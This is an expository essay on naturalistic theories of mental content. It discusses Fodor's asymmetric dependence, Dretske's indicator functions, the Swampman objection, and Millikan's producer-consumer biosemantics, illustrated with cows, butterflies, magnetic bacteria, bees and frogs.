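The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes two more problems. Ideal conditions do not exclude the retinal pattern, which also occurs in daylight. Even if COW means *cow* in daylight, we need a reason to think it means the same at night, when both cows and horses trigger it.

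Thoughts can also have the wrong causes even when conditions are good and the thinker's senses work properly. In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian imagines someone in Australia who sees a currawong, a bird that looks rather like a magpie, and concludes that it is a magpie because they believe there are no currawongs in Australia. To guarantee that only magpies cause thoughts of magpies, the conditions would have to exclude every set of beliefs that could mislead someone in this way. There is no end to such beliefs, and we could not identify them in the brain without already knowing what makes a brain state a belief about magpies.

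A theory of meaning also has to exclude some causes that don't involve error. Thinking about horses can lead someone to think about cows, and so can the question "What kind of animal is sometimes named 'Bessie'?" COW should still mean *cow* in these cases, not *cow or question about Bessie*.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987 and revised in 1990, does not single out a learning period or a set of ideal conditions. It compares the causal links themselves. Horses in the dark cause COW only because cows do, whereas cows would cause COW even if horses didn't. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, COW means *cow* if:

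1. it is a law that cows cause COW;
2. whenever something other than a cow actually causes COW, its doing so depends on cows causing COW, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of one link having produced the other in the past.

We can apply the second condition to the horse by imagining that we break each link in turn. If the farmer's brain changed so that cows no longer triggered COW, horses in the dark would stop triggering it too, since they did so only by looking like cows. But if the farmer put on night-vision goggles, horses would stop triggering COW, but cows would still trigger it. The horse link therefore depends on the cow link but not the reverse, so COW means *cow* and is false when a horse causes it.

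Boghossian quotes a more exact version in terms of possible worlds. Some world in which only cows cause COW must be nearer to ours than any world in which something else causes COW and cows don't. Requiring cows to cause COW in every world where anything does would be too strong, because in some distant worlds the same brain state means *cat*.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food already did, but salivation doesn't mean *food*. Fodor claims that the three conditions are sufficient for content, but not that they are necessary.

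The theory allows a state to keep its meaning whatever causes it, including questions and other thoughts, but it still faces the distance problem. Suppose cows trigger COW through just one retinal pattern. If the pattern stopped triggering COW, cows would stop triggering it too. If cows started to look different, they would stop triggering COW, but the pattern would still trigger it. The cow link therefore depends on the pattern link and not the other way round, so the theory implies that COW means the pattern.

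Fodor replies that people do not rely on one pattern or a fixed list of them. With enough background knowledge, almost any glimpse or smell can make someone think of a cow, and he denies that an endless disjunction of such cues can be the content of a simple concept. But this doesn't show that COW means *cow*. The second condition requires the links from the cues to depend on the link from cows, yet each cue could go on triggering COW even if cows no longer produced it. His reply also does not apply to an animal that recognises its prey by a single visual cue.

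Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that an electrode in the brain could trigger COW whether or not cows did. The second condition would then fail, and the theory would give COW no content. A defender could reply that the condition applies only to actual causes, and surgeons rarely put electrodes in people's brains. But then, on this theory, a single operation could remove the basis for saying that a patient's thoughts of cows are about cows.

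Substances we can't tell apart cause trouble for Fodor's theory. Boghossian imagines a liquid, ABC, that differs from water only in ways that would show up in gravity too strong for us to survive. Anything we can do to stop ABC from triggering our thoughts of water would also stop water from triggering them, so neither link depends on the other in the way Fodor needs. Fodor responds by adding the condition that only things that have actually caused a state can be part of its content. This excludes ABC if it exists only on Pluto. But Boghossian then supposes that our lakes contain traces of it. We would call it an impurity in water, while Fodor's theory would have to count it as part of what "water" means. The new condition also implies that the concept of a unicorn must be complex, because no unicorn has ever caused a thought.

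The most serious objection is that the theory may be circular, because it must explain why the horse link depends on the cow link without presupposing what COW means. Saying that the farmer takes the horse for a cow already assumes that COW means *cow*. A purely physical explanation would be that both animals produce the same retinal pattern, but then both links depend on the pattern's link to COW, and neither seems to depend on the other.

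Boghossian raises a related doubt about the nearness of possible worlds, using XYZ, an imaginary liquid that people would mistake for water but could in principle learn to distinguish from it. Fodor argues that a world where only water triggers our thoughts of water is nearer than one where only XYZ does. We would have to become able to tell the liquids apart to reach either world, but to reach the XYZ world we would also have to lose our disposition to use "water" only for the same kind of stuff as our local samples. This disposition is an intention, but Fodor says we can count its loss as an extra change without mentioning that the disposition is an intention.

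Boghossian answers that the other changes may not be equally large. Perhaps a slight change to our noses would let us smell XYZ infallibly, while detecting water infallibly would take enormous changes. The XYZ world could then be closer in purely physical terms, even with the extra change. Fodor could say that a change in what we intend counts for more than a change in our noses, but he would then be using content to measure the distance between worlds. Boghossian seems to have the stronger argument.

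### Is covariation the wrong place to start?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) that these repairs are wrong to start from covariation. A state with content represents things as being a certain way, so it can be true or false. Covariation alone does not give a state this kind of content. The number of a tree's rings increases with its age, for example, but the rings are neither true nor false.

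Hutto and Myin present naturalists with a dilemma, which they call the hard problem of content. If information is just covariation, it is scientifically respectable but has no content. If information already has content, naturalists have assumed what they set out to explain. Hutto and Myin conclude that perception and the minds of simple animals involve no content, and that content appears only with language and shared social practices.

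Naturalists can accept, as Dretske did, that covariation is not content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how his later theory combined information with function, so that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Covariation is only one ingredient of this theory. Just as the atoms in a clock do not each need to tell the time, the ingredients of a theory of content do not each need to have truth conditions.

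Hutto and Myin reply that adding functions is not enough either. They accept that natural selection can direct an animal's responses towards certain things, but deny that this makes the responses true or false. This claim about functions needs its own argument, because something built partly from covariation might have truth conditions even though covariation alone does not.

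## Biological function and Dretske's theory of indicators

A heart regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but the heart's function is to pump blood, so a heart that stops pumping has failed to perform its function. Correlation provides no such standard for failure. Dretske's later theory tries to get one from function, so that an internal state can be wrong in roughly the way a heart can be faulty.

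### Selected functions

On the most widely held account, pumping blood is the heart's function because it helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, and so pass on the genes for building hearts. Their hearts also thumped, but the thumping did nothing to spread those genes. A *selected function* is an effect of a trait that explains, through a history of selection, why the trait exists or persists. In an influential version by the philosopher Karen Neander, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an item's function is to do whatever earlier items of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the underlying genes.

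This makes malfunction possible. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did, not on what this one can do. This standard for malfunction is purely descriptive. Saying that a heart is malfunctioning doesn't imply that anyone ought to repair it, so a naturalist can appeal to functions without assuming any facts about what ought to happen.

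Functions can also change. Penguins' flippers descend from wings but are no longer for flying, so some philosophers base functions only on recent selection. Selection doesn't have to act on genes, either. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, define a device's proper function as an outcome it was selected for bringing about, whether by natural selection, reinforcement learning, explicit design or some other suitable process. Design doesn't help explain underived content, because designers' intentions are already about things. But learning can strengthen a response because of the response's effects, without anyone intending this.

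Another notion of function makes no reference to history. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function, now called its *causal-role function*, is whatever it contributes to a complex activity of the system we are analysing. The heart's causal-role function in circulation is to pump. If we were explaining how a doctor with a stethoscope detects a faulty valve, the sound of the heartbeat would also have a causal-role function.

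Supporters of selected functions accept that biologists often analyse systems in this way, but object that this kind of analysis doesn't account for malfunction. If a part's causal-role functions are among the things it is actually disposed to do, a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping, and so isn't failing to perform it. Some defenders of causal-role functions reply that biology can do without malfunction, and others that a malfunctioning part is one that works in a statistically unusual way. But if a virus damaged most people's hearts, weak pumping would be statistically normal and still be a malfunction. Taking the average over a longer period could avoid this, but then whether a part is malfunctioning would depend partly on the past, as it does for selected functions.

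### How a state acquires the function of indicating

Dretske uses "indicate" for carrying information in his strict sense, which requires a probability of 1, so nothing can indicate a condition that does not hold. In 1986 he proposed that a representation is a state with the *function* of indicating something. Because things do not always perform their functions, such a state can occur when what it is supposed to indicate is absent, and then it misrepresents.

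Dretske's 1988 book, *Explaining Behavior*, describes how learning can give a state this function. Suppose a young bird snaps at any butterfly it can catch, and one local species with orange and black wings is toxic. Let F be the presence of a toxic butterfly, C the state of the bird's visual system that orange and black wings produce, and M the movement of turning away.

1. At first, C indicates F, because every orange and black butterfly in the wood is toxic. But C has no particular influence on what the bird does, and indicating F is not its function, any more than it is the function of smoke to indicate fire.
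2. The bird eats several of these butterflies and vomits each time.
3. Conditioning then connects C to M, so that the bird turns away whenever C occurs. The connection forms because C indicates F. If toxic butterflies had been no more common among the orange and black ones than among the rest, turning away from those colours would not have spared the bird anything.
4. C now has the function of indicating F, because this is what learning recruited it to do. For Dretske, C therefore represents that a toxic butterfly is there.
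5. The following summer, a harmless species with the same colours arrives. It causes C, and the bird turns away. No toxic butterfly is present, so C misrepresents.

Stich notes that Dretske counts a representation that shapes behaviour in this way as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reduces the learning to three conditions: an internal state correlates with a feature of the environment, the system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. The third condition excludes many of the correlations that were problems for simpler theories. Suppose the toxic butterflies fly only in the late morning. C then indicates the time of day as well as the butterfly. But the butterflies would have made the bird sick at any hour, so the correlation with the time does not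 explain why C came to make the bird turn away. C therefore doesn't represent that it is late morning.

This improves on Dretske's 1981 theory, which seemed to need a teacher's intentions to make taking a horse for a cow a mistake. The bird doesn't need a teacher, because if it had eaten harmless orange and black butterflies while it was learning, they would not have made it sick and would have weakened the connection between C and M.

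However, Dretske's strict definition of indicating still causes a problem. Suppose one in ten of the orange and black butterflies had been harmless from the start. The bird would probably still have learned to avoid them all, since nine in ten would have made it sick. But given C, the probability of a toxic butterfly would have been only 0.9. C would therefore never have indicated a toxic butterfly, so learning could not have recruited C because it indicated one.

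The obvious remedy is to require only that C raise the probability of F, which is the natural reading of Butlin's "correlates". But C then carries information about toxic butterflies even when a harmless one causes it. If C's function were only to carry this information, it would be performing its function even while misleading the bird. A theorist who weakens the definition therefore has to explain error differently. They could say that C is correct when a toxic butterfly is there, because the correlation with toxic butterflies explains why learning connected C to turning away.

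### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske also wanted to answer the worry that a representation's content has no effect on behavior because its physical vehicle does all the causing. When the bird turns away, light from the wings causes C, and C makes the muscles contract, apparently regardless of what C represents.

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, replies that a causal explanation of behaviour can cite two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* is regularly followed by its effect. A *structuring cause* makes the triggering cause produce that effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer's mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Someone who asks why the cursor moved just now may want to hear about the mouse, but someone who asks why moving the mouse shifts the cursor rather than switching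 off the screen wants to hear about the programming.

C triggers the bird's turning away. The structuring cause is that C indicated toxic butterflies while the bird was learning, which is why C now makes the bird turn away instead of snapping. According to Dretske, we cite a structuring cause of this kind when we explain an animal's behaviour by what it believes. A neuroscientist could give a complete account of how C moves the muscles without competing with this explanation, which concerns why C came to move them in that way.

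*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a common complaint that Dretske answers the wrong question. He explains why one type of state causes one type of movement, but critics wanted to know how content contributes each time a particular state causes a particular movement. Dretske can reply that behaviour is the whole process of C causing M, not just the movement M, and that structuring causes explain why this process takes place at all. This seems reasonable, but it means accepting that content does not help to trigger the bird's movement away from the butterfly.

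Dretske's theory also has a difficulty with timing. When learning connected C to M because C indicated toxic butterflies, C did not yet have the function of indicating them. Strictly speaking, then, the structuring cause is a past correlation, and C's content is one of its results. The theory still links content closely to the explanation of behaviour, because saying what C represents identifies the correlation that led to the wiring. But it doesn't show that content is itself a cause.

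The theory applies only to some behaviour. Another species of bird might turn away from orange and black wings the first time it sees them. In a newly hatched bird of this kind, C causes M because ancestors with that wiring survived, and nothing C has indicated during the bird's own life helped to set up that connection. Dretske therefore held in 1988 that content can explain only learned behaviour.

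Butlin reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked why evolution or design couldn't play the same role as learning. One answer is that thermostats and plants would then qualify as agents. The flowers of the scarlet gilia change colour at the height of summer, so the plant must have an internal state that correlates with the season and causes the change, but it is odd to say that thought governs the colour of its flowers. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying, and it does seem to show only that the learning requirement gives a convenient result. The requirement may not even exclude everything Dretske would have wanted to exclude, since Butlin argues that a trained image classifier meets all three conditions. Shea adds that Dretske's explanation covers only instrumental conditioning, in which rewards or punishments shape what an animal does. People and animals also learn a lot without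 either, as when someone picks up the pattern of a bird's song just by hearing it.

### What magnetic bacteria indicate

The bird example rests on the assumption that C acquired the function of indicating toxic butterflies. But C indicated toxic butterflies only by indicating orange and black wings, and both correlations help explain why learning connected C to turning away. If C's function is to indicate the wings, it is correct when the harmless species arrives.

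Dretske raised this problem in 1986 with the marine bacteria whose internal magnets guide them down towards water with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up towards the surface, where the oxygen kills them. This seems to be an example of what Dretske was looking for, "nature's way of making a mistake", but whether it is depends on what the magnets have the function of indicating. There are at least three candidates, and we can distinguish them by also considering northern bacteria moved to the southern hemisphere, where swimming north takes them upwards.

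| What the magnets might indicate | In home waters | Near a bar magnet that leads them up | After a move to the southern hemisphere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The direction of oxygen-poor water | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| The direction of the earth's magnetic north | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| The direction of north in the local magnetic field, whatever its source | Correct | Correct | Correct |

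Natural selection doesn't determine which row is correct. The magnets helped ancestral bacteria find oxygen-poor water by lining up with the local field, which in those waters was the earth's, so selection for indicating any one of these was also selection for indicating the others. If the last row is correct, the bacteria near the bar magnet have made no mistake and are just unlucky.

The difficulty is a version of the distance problem, which also affects human vision, so it would remain even if we were willing to say that bacteria do not represent anything.

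Adding more ways to detect the same thing doesn't by itself make the content determinate. If the bacteria could also find oxygen-poor water by sensing where the light is dimmer, their internal state might have the function of indicating *magnetic north or dimmer light*. Dretske therefore suggested in 1986 that determinate content requires an animal that can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing. The bird might learn to recognise the toxic butterflies by their smell, then by their slow flight, and so on. Since the cues would keep changing while the toxic butterflies stayed the same, there would be no fixed list of cues that C always had the function of indicating.

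Whether this works is controversial. At any moment the bird has learned only a finite number of cues, so a critic can say that C's function is to indicate one or another of them, and that its content changes each time the bird learns a new one. Dretske has to insist that C keeps a single function through these changes, which is close to assuming the answer. The suggestion also appears to rule out misrepresentation in innate sensory systems that cannot learn new cues, and by 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped it as a general requirement. Millikan instead looks at what the system that uses a signal needs in order to succeed.

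### Swampman

Even if we can use a theory to decide between oxygen and magnetic north, it may seem strange for the content of a thought to depend on the distant past. Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987) contains the best-known story about this. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys the body of Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy, and nobody notices any difference.

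Philosophers have turned the story into an argument against theories that base content on selected functions.

1. If such a theory is true, a creature's states have content only if selection or learning has given functions to those states or to the mechanisms that produce or use them.
2. When Swampman first appears, neither selection nor learning has given anything in him a function.
3. So if the theory is true, none of Swampman's states has any content at that moment.
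4. But some of them do have content. For example, he believes that he is standing in a swamp.
5. So the theory is false.

The fourth premise is plausible because Swampman's brain works exactly as Davidson's did. If we predict what he will do by assuming that he has Davidson's beliefs and desires, we will be right as often as we would have been about Davidson. The premise is also supported by the view, held by many philosophers, that what someone experiences depends only on the present physical state of their body. If that is true, Swampman can have a sensation of red, and it then seems to him that something is red, which is already a state with content. Dretske rejected this view of experience. Neander accepted that a creature could be conscious without having states that are about anything.

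#### Accepting that Swampman has no thoughts

Davidson told the Swampman story to support the view that thought needs a history. Swampman doesn't recognise his friends because "it can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place." The sound "house" also means nothing when he makes it, because he did not learn it in a setting that could give it a meaning.

Those who agree have to explain why so many people feel otherwise. Neander suggests that we are applying a habit that works well in real life. Anything in nature as intricate as an eye is the product of selection, so when we see something just like an eye, we assume that it is for seeing. Swampman is an imaginary exception, so on this account we misjudge both his eyes and his thoughts. But someone could accept this explanation of our judgements about functions and still think that Swampman has beliefs. They would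 only have to deny that beliefs depend on functions, which is the point in dispute.

#### Comparing content with a species

Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, compares thoughts with species. An animal has to be born of other dogs to be a dog, so a perfect replica that formed by accident would not be one. Yet *dog* is a scientifically useful kind, because we can learn about most dogs by studying a few. These inferences work because dogs have genes copied from common ancestors and face similar selection pressures. Millikan thinks that *belief* and *desire* are also historical kinds, and that Swampman has no beliefs, just as he is not a member of *Homo sapiens*.

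Millikan denies that Swampman belongs to the same kind as humans, though she accepts that we can learn about him by studying people. She accepts the inference that humans have a salivation reflex, so Davidson probably had one, so Swampman probably has one. But humans resemble Davidson because they share a history with him, while Swampman resembles him because they share an inner structure, so there is no single reason why Swampman should resemble humans in general.

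Others compare content with water. In 1700 it was natural to think that water could exist without H2O, but this was never possible, because water is H2O. Similarly, a Swampman with thoughts may be imaginable but impossible. The philosopher David Papineau defends a weaker version of this reply. He holds that content depends on selection in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman with thoughts would not be a counterexample. Peter Schulte objects that teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on functions, is meant to be an account of what content *is*, and it cannot be one if content could exist without functions.

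Shea thinks that Millikan's comparison only postpones the question. The success of our predictions about Swampman suggests that he shares some present property with us, and Millikan does not show why this property could not play content's explanatory role. Shea seems right, since the example of species shows that a scientific kind can depend on history, but not that content is such a kind.

#### Functions that arise later

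Shea's own reply starts from the idea that content is supposed to explain how a creature behaves successfully in its environment. When Swampman first appears, he has not done anything yet, and it is unclear whether anything he might do would count as a success or a failure. He has no contents, but he also has no successful behavior for contents to explain.

But Swampman soon starts to do things that keep him alive, and to learn from the results. If he picks blackberries and enjoys them, he becomes more likely to pick them again. His behaviour then has a history of stabilisation, which for Shea is enough to give it functions and to give his internal states content. Davidson says something similar in a footnote: an object created by accident or artifice could think once it has had time to acquire the right causal history. Landau and Keren suggest that language models, which have no evolutionary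 history, can likewise acquire content through learning.

Shea points out that this reply does not rescue every theory of this kind. If a few days of learning are enough for content, anyone whose theory requires millions of years of evolution needs to explain why. Dretske's 1988 theory fares better because it requires only learning. It still implies that Swampman picks his first blackberry without representing it, although his brain guides his hand just as Davidson's would have. Shea can say that one movement does not yet make a pattern of success, but many people will still find the implication hard to believe.

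#### Functions without history

We could also reject the first premise's demand for a history. Rosa Cao observes that historical theories fit awkwardly with intuitions about Swampman and with psychology and neuroscience, where researchers posit representations freely. Bence Nanay proposes that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because the animal would be better off if it did. Nanay combines this, for states that directly guide action, with Dretske's idea that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A swamp-replica of our trained bird would then represent toxic butterflies from its first moment, since it would benefit from having a state that indicates them.

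But an organ could help an animal in many ways that are not its function. An animal would be fitter if its heart also produced antibiotics, but a heart that doesn't is not malfunctioning. Nanay needs to restrict which possibilities count, which is hard to do without looking at what hearts have done in the past. Gualtiero Piccinini's theory avoids this problem by defining functions as *regular* contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. To decide what is regular, however, we have to compare the organism with a population, which may include past members, and Swampman does not clearly belong to one.

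Millikan argues that no theory based on present dispositions can determine what Swampman's thoughts refer to. His actual encounters are not enough, because he may never come across molybdenum, and he may mistake his wife's sister for his wife without ever finding out. So the theory has to cover how he *would* respond in other situations, and it needs a principle for choosing them. If the situations include his wife in a perfect disguise, he has no general disposition to recognise her. If they include a theme park full of mechanical rabbits, he has "rabbit" thoughts in response to machines as well as animals. We also have to decide whether he may use glasses, a telescope or an electron microscope.

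A principle that counts only normal situations does not work for Swampman, because what is normal for a deep-sea fish is not normal for a human, and he has no species or past to settle what is normal for him. Millikan admits that this puts the burden of proof on the other side and does not show that a suitable principle is impossible. The burden is still heavy, because the ideal-conditions theories discussed earlier failed for lack of such a principle.

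## Producers and consumers: Millikan, Neander and what the frog's signal means

Dretske could not settle whether the magnets in marine bacteria indicate oxygen-poor water or magnetic north, because selection for indicating either one was also selection for indicating the other. Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory, known as *biosemantics*, explains what a signal represents by what happens after it. Swimming the way the magnets point has helped bacteria only because it took them to water with little oxygen, so on her theory the magnets represent the direction of such water. They misrepresent it when a bar magnet leads a bacterium up to the surface.

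### What the consumer needs

For Millikan, every representation has a *producer* that makes it and one or more *consumers* that respond to it, and natural selection or learning has shaped them to cooperate. They can be separate animals, as when a beaver senses danger and slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. They can also be parts of one animal, such as a frog's visual system and the mechanism that shoots out its tongue. The representation's content is, roughly, whatever must be true for the consumer to perform its function in the way that explains why the consumer exists.

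One of Millikan's favourite examples is the honeybee. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, waggling along a short straight run. Other bees follow the dance and then fly out. We can work out what a dance represents in four steps.

1. The consumers are the bees that follow the dance, and the function of their response is to get nectar.
2. On some past occasions, responding in this way did get nectar, and this is why bees still respond in this way.
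3. A certain relation between the dances and the world explains those successes. Suppose that the nectar lay at the same angle from the sun as the run made with the vertical, and a kilometre away for each second of waggling. The bees flew according to this rule and found nectar because it was where the rule placed it.
4. The same rule gives the content of today's dance. A two-second run at 40 degrees to the right of vertical represents nectar two kilometres away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun, even if there is no nectar there.

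Millikan calls this a *mapping rule*. Changes in the dance correspond to changes in what it represents, so turning the run by ten degrees shifts the represented direction of the nectar by ten degrees. The rule therefore covers dances that no bee has ever performed. Millikan (1995) makes a similar point about chameleons in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. A chameleon on an unusual background may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before. The pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the skin to the background.

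Millikan calls the conditions in the second and third steps *Normal*, capitalized to mark a technical term. A Normal condition helps to explain how earlier consumers succeeded on the occasions that kept their kind in existence, and it need not be common. Millikan identifies these conditions from the consumer's history, whereas theories that relied on ideal conditions had trouble saying which conditions were ideal without mentioning content.

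A representation can be false even when the behaviour it guides succeeds. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, not knowing that it has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets its water, but its belief that there is water in the stream is still false. The belief's function was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream, and it did not do that.

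### Signals that are usually false

A signal can be false most of the time, because its content depends on the occasions that explain the consumer's success. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and look up when they hear the eagle call. Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that most eagle calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes.

Such a system could evolve because a false alarm harms a monkey much less than a missed eagle. Suppose looking up takes 1 unit of effort and ignoring an eagle does harm equal to 1,000. Calling is then worthwhile whenever the probability of an eagle is above 1 in 1,000. If only one call in fifty is a response to an eagle, a listener who always looks up uses 50 units of effort over fifty calls and avoids harm equal to 1,000. Looking up has helped monkeys only when there was an eagle, so the call represents an eagle,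 even though it occurs with clouds and aeroplanes far more often. A theory on which a signal represents whatever it usually accompanies would therefore get the call's content wrong.

Millikan makes the same point about functions in general. The function of blinking is to keep things out of the eye, even if most blinks keep nothing out.

### Describing and directing at once

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that someone can use the same list of groceries to say what to buy or to record what they have bought. If the list and the bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag in the first case and in the list in the second. Millikan calls the first use *directive* and the second *descriptive*, and argues that the simplest representations are both at once. She calls these *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

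When a hen finds food, it calls its chicks. The call's function is to bring them to the food, so its directive content is that they should come and eat. They will get fed only if there is food where the hen is, so the call's descriptive content is that there is food there. The call leads directly to the chicks' movement, without their having to believe that there is food, recall that they want some and work out what to do. By contrast, a person's belief that there is an umbrella in the cupboard can lead them to fetch it, lend it to a friend or conclude that Susan has returned it, depending on their other beliefs and desires. Millikan therefore thinks that pushmi-pullyu representations, such as the hen's call, are more primitive than a description and an instruction joined together, since an animal needs some capacity for inference to use either of those separately.

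Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that, given the rest of the theory, *every* representation would have to be pushmi-pullyu. The argument has some force, because anything with a consumer has effects that the consumer is supposed to produce and conditions that must hold for the consumer to succeed, and the hen's call got its two contents from these. Millikan can answer that a belief about an umbrella has no particular action as its function. But then the difference between such a belief and the hen's call depends on how flexibly the consumer uses the signal, which seems to be a matter of degree. The issue also matters for neuroscience, where researchers ascribe content to motor commands and error signals as well as to states that describe the world, as Ward (2026) notes in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*.

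### What is left for information

Dretske said that a representation has the function of indicating something. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* sets out Millikan's two objections. The first is the familiar one that a probability of 1 is too strict a standard for the signs animals rely on. The second is that a selected function is an effect, and carrying information is not an effect of a signal. Whether a bee's dance carries information about nectar depends on how the dance came about, but selection can only favour what the dance does afterwards, such as sending other bees to the right place.

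In Millikan's theory, natural information is still the means by which producers do their job. According to Metapsychology's review of *Varieties of Meaning*, Millikan's 2004 book, producers do not have the purpose of making natural signs, but they do make them when they perform their functions in the normal way. A sick bee that waggles at random might happen to perform the right dance for a patch of clover, and the other bees would follow it and find nectar. Millikan would count this dance as true even though it carries no information about the clover, whereas Dretske would say it failed in its function of indicating the nectar.

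Shea argued in 2007 that information needs a larger role. If a signal's content is *defined* as the condition under which the consumer succeeds, the signal's truth doesn't seem to explain much about why the consumer succeeded. Millikan's *An Input Condition for Teleosemantics?* (2007) replies to this argument. By 2017, though, Millikan held that any representation produced in the Normal way carries natural information about its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this is an addition to the original theory.

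### Frogs, toads and moving dummies

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve. They used magnets to move objects across the inside of a hemisphere in front of the frog. Most fibres fell into four groups, which responded to edges, small convex shapes, moving edges and dimming light. A fibre in the second group fired strongly when a small dark object entered its part of the visual field and moved about, but not when the overall lighting changed.

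The team then tried a colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view. Waving the photograph had no effect on these fibres. They fired vigorously when the experimenters moved a fly-sized object across the still photograph, but did not fire when the object and photograph moved together. The paper suggests that this is what we would expect of a system for detecting a bug within reach. Frogs ignore motionless insects and will leap at almost anything of the right size that moves in the right way.

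From the late 1960s the zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert studied common toads more systematically. A toad sat in a glass container while a piece of black cardboard circled it against a white background, and Ewert counted how often the toad turned towards it. When the cardboard was a thin strip moving lengthwise, like a worm, toads turned more often as it got longer, up to a limit. When the same strip stood upright, at right angles to its movement, they turned less often as it got longer, and soon not at all. Toads turned towards small squares and ducked or turned away from large ones.

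Ewert also recorded from the toad's brain. Cells in the retina did not distinguish the worm-like strip from the upright one the way the toads did, but the firing of certain cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, matched the toads' preferences quite well. After damage to the region just in front of the tectum, toads no longer distinguished prey from other moving things and tried to catch even large objects. So a toad doesn't recognise prey with its eyes alone, and "small, dark and moving" is only a rough description of what its brain picks out.

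Philosophers usually discuss a simplified frog with a single signal that makes it snap. Three proposals about what the signal means have been popular, and they differ on which snaps count as mistakes.

| Content of the signal | Fly passes | Edible beetle passes | Lead pellet passes | Damaged frog snaps at a hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fly | True | False | False | False |
| Frog food | True | True | False | False |
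| Small, dark, moving thing | True | True | True | False |

### Can selection choose between them?

Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection cannot determine which row is right. Where frogs evolved, the small dark things that flew past were nearly always flies. Frogs with a mechanism for catching flies would have caught the same things, and left as many offspring, as frogs with a mechanism for catching small dark things. As Fodor puts it, Darwin cares how many flies you eat, but not "what description you eat them under". If functions are indeterminate in this way, so are any contents that depend on them.

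A common reply to the indeterminacy problem uses a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated with a child's toy. Balls of different sizes fall through a series of holes, and only the smallest, which also happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small, because their size gets them through the holes. In the same way, two properties can always occur together although only one of them affects survival. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, calls this the most common reply and notes that Goode and Griffiths seriously criticized it in a well-known paper.

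Sober's distinction does answer part of Fodor's argument. Being a small dark thing and being food are different properties, even if the same objects have both, and they matter at different points. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024), a dark speck crosses the frog's field of vision and forms an image on its retina, a neural signal occurs, the frog shoots out its tongue and swallows the speck, and the speck turns out to be a nourishing insect. The signal occurred because the speck was small and dark, and snapping helped the frog to survive because the speck was nourishing. The mechanism would not have spread if small dark things had not been food, or if food had been large and pale. Both properties therefore help explain why frogs have the mechanism, and the distinction does not tell us which of them the signal represents. To decide that, we need a reason to look at the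 signal's causes rather than its use, or the reverse.

### The case for food

Millikan looks at how the frog's snapping mechanism uses the signal. The mechanism's function is to feed the frog, and for it to do this in the Normal way, the signal has to correspond to food. It needn't correspond to a *fly*, because beetles are nourishing too. The same reasoning deals with the distance problem, because the image on the retina and the light from the fly don't nourish the frog.

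A supporter of *small dark thing* might reply that this content can also explain the frog's success. Where frogs hunt, a small dark moving thing is probably an insect, so a frog that swallows such things will probably get fed. Millikan objects that this explanation is statistical, whereas the theory requires a *causal* explanation of earlier frogs' success. What those frogs swallowed nourished them because it was food, not because it was dark.

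Papineau reaches a similar view with a general formula. Suppose a consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a signal R with behaviour B. Then R represents the condition C that ensures that B will lead to E. If E were always survival and reproduction, C would have to include everything that survival requires. Papineau avoids this by giving each part of an animal a *specific function*, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have when we analyse the animal into parts at that level. The heart's specific function is to pump, so it has done its job even if failed lungs leave the blood without oxygen. Similarly, a desire for water has done its job once water is in the body, even if a diseased stomach prevents the water from doing any good. But we still have to decide what the frog's snapping mechanism is immediately for. If it is to get *food* into the stomach,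 the signal represents food. If it is only to catch whatever is flying past, the content is much closer to *small moving thing*, and Fodor's problem arises again for the consumer.

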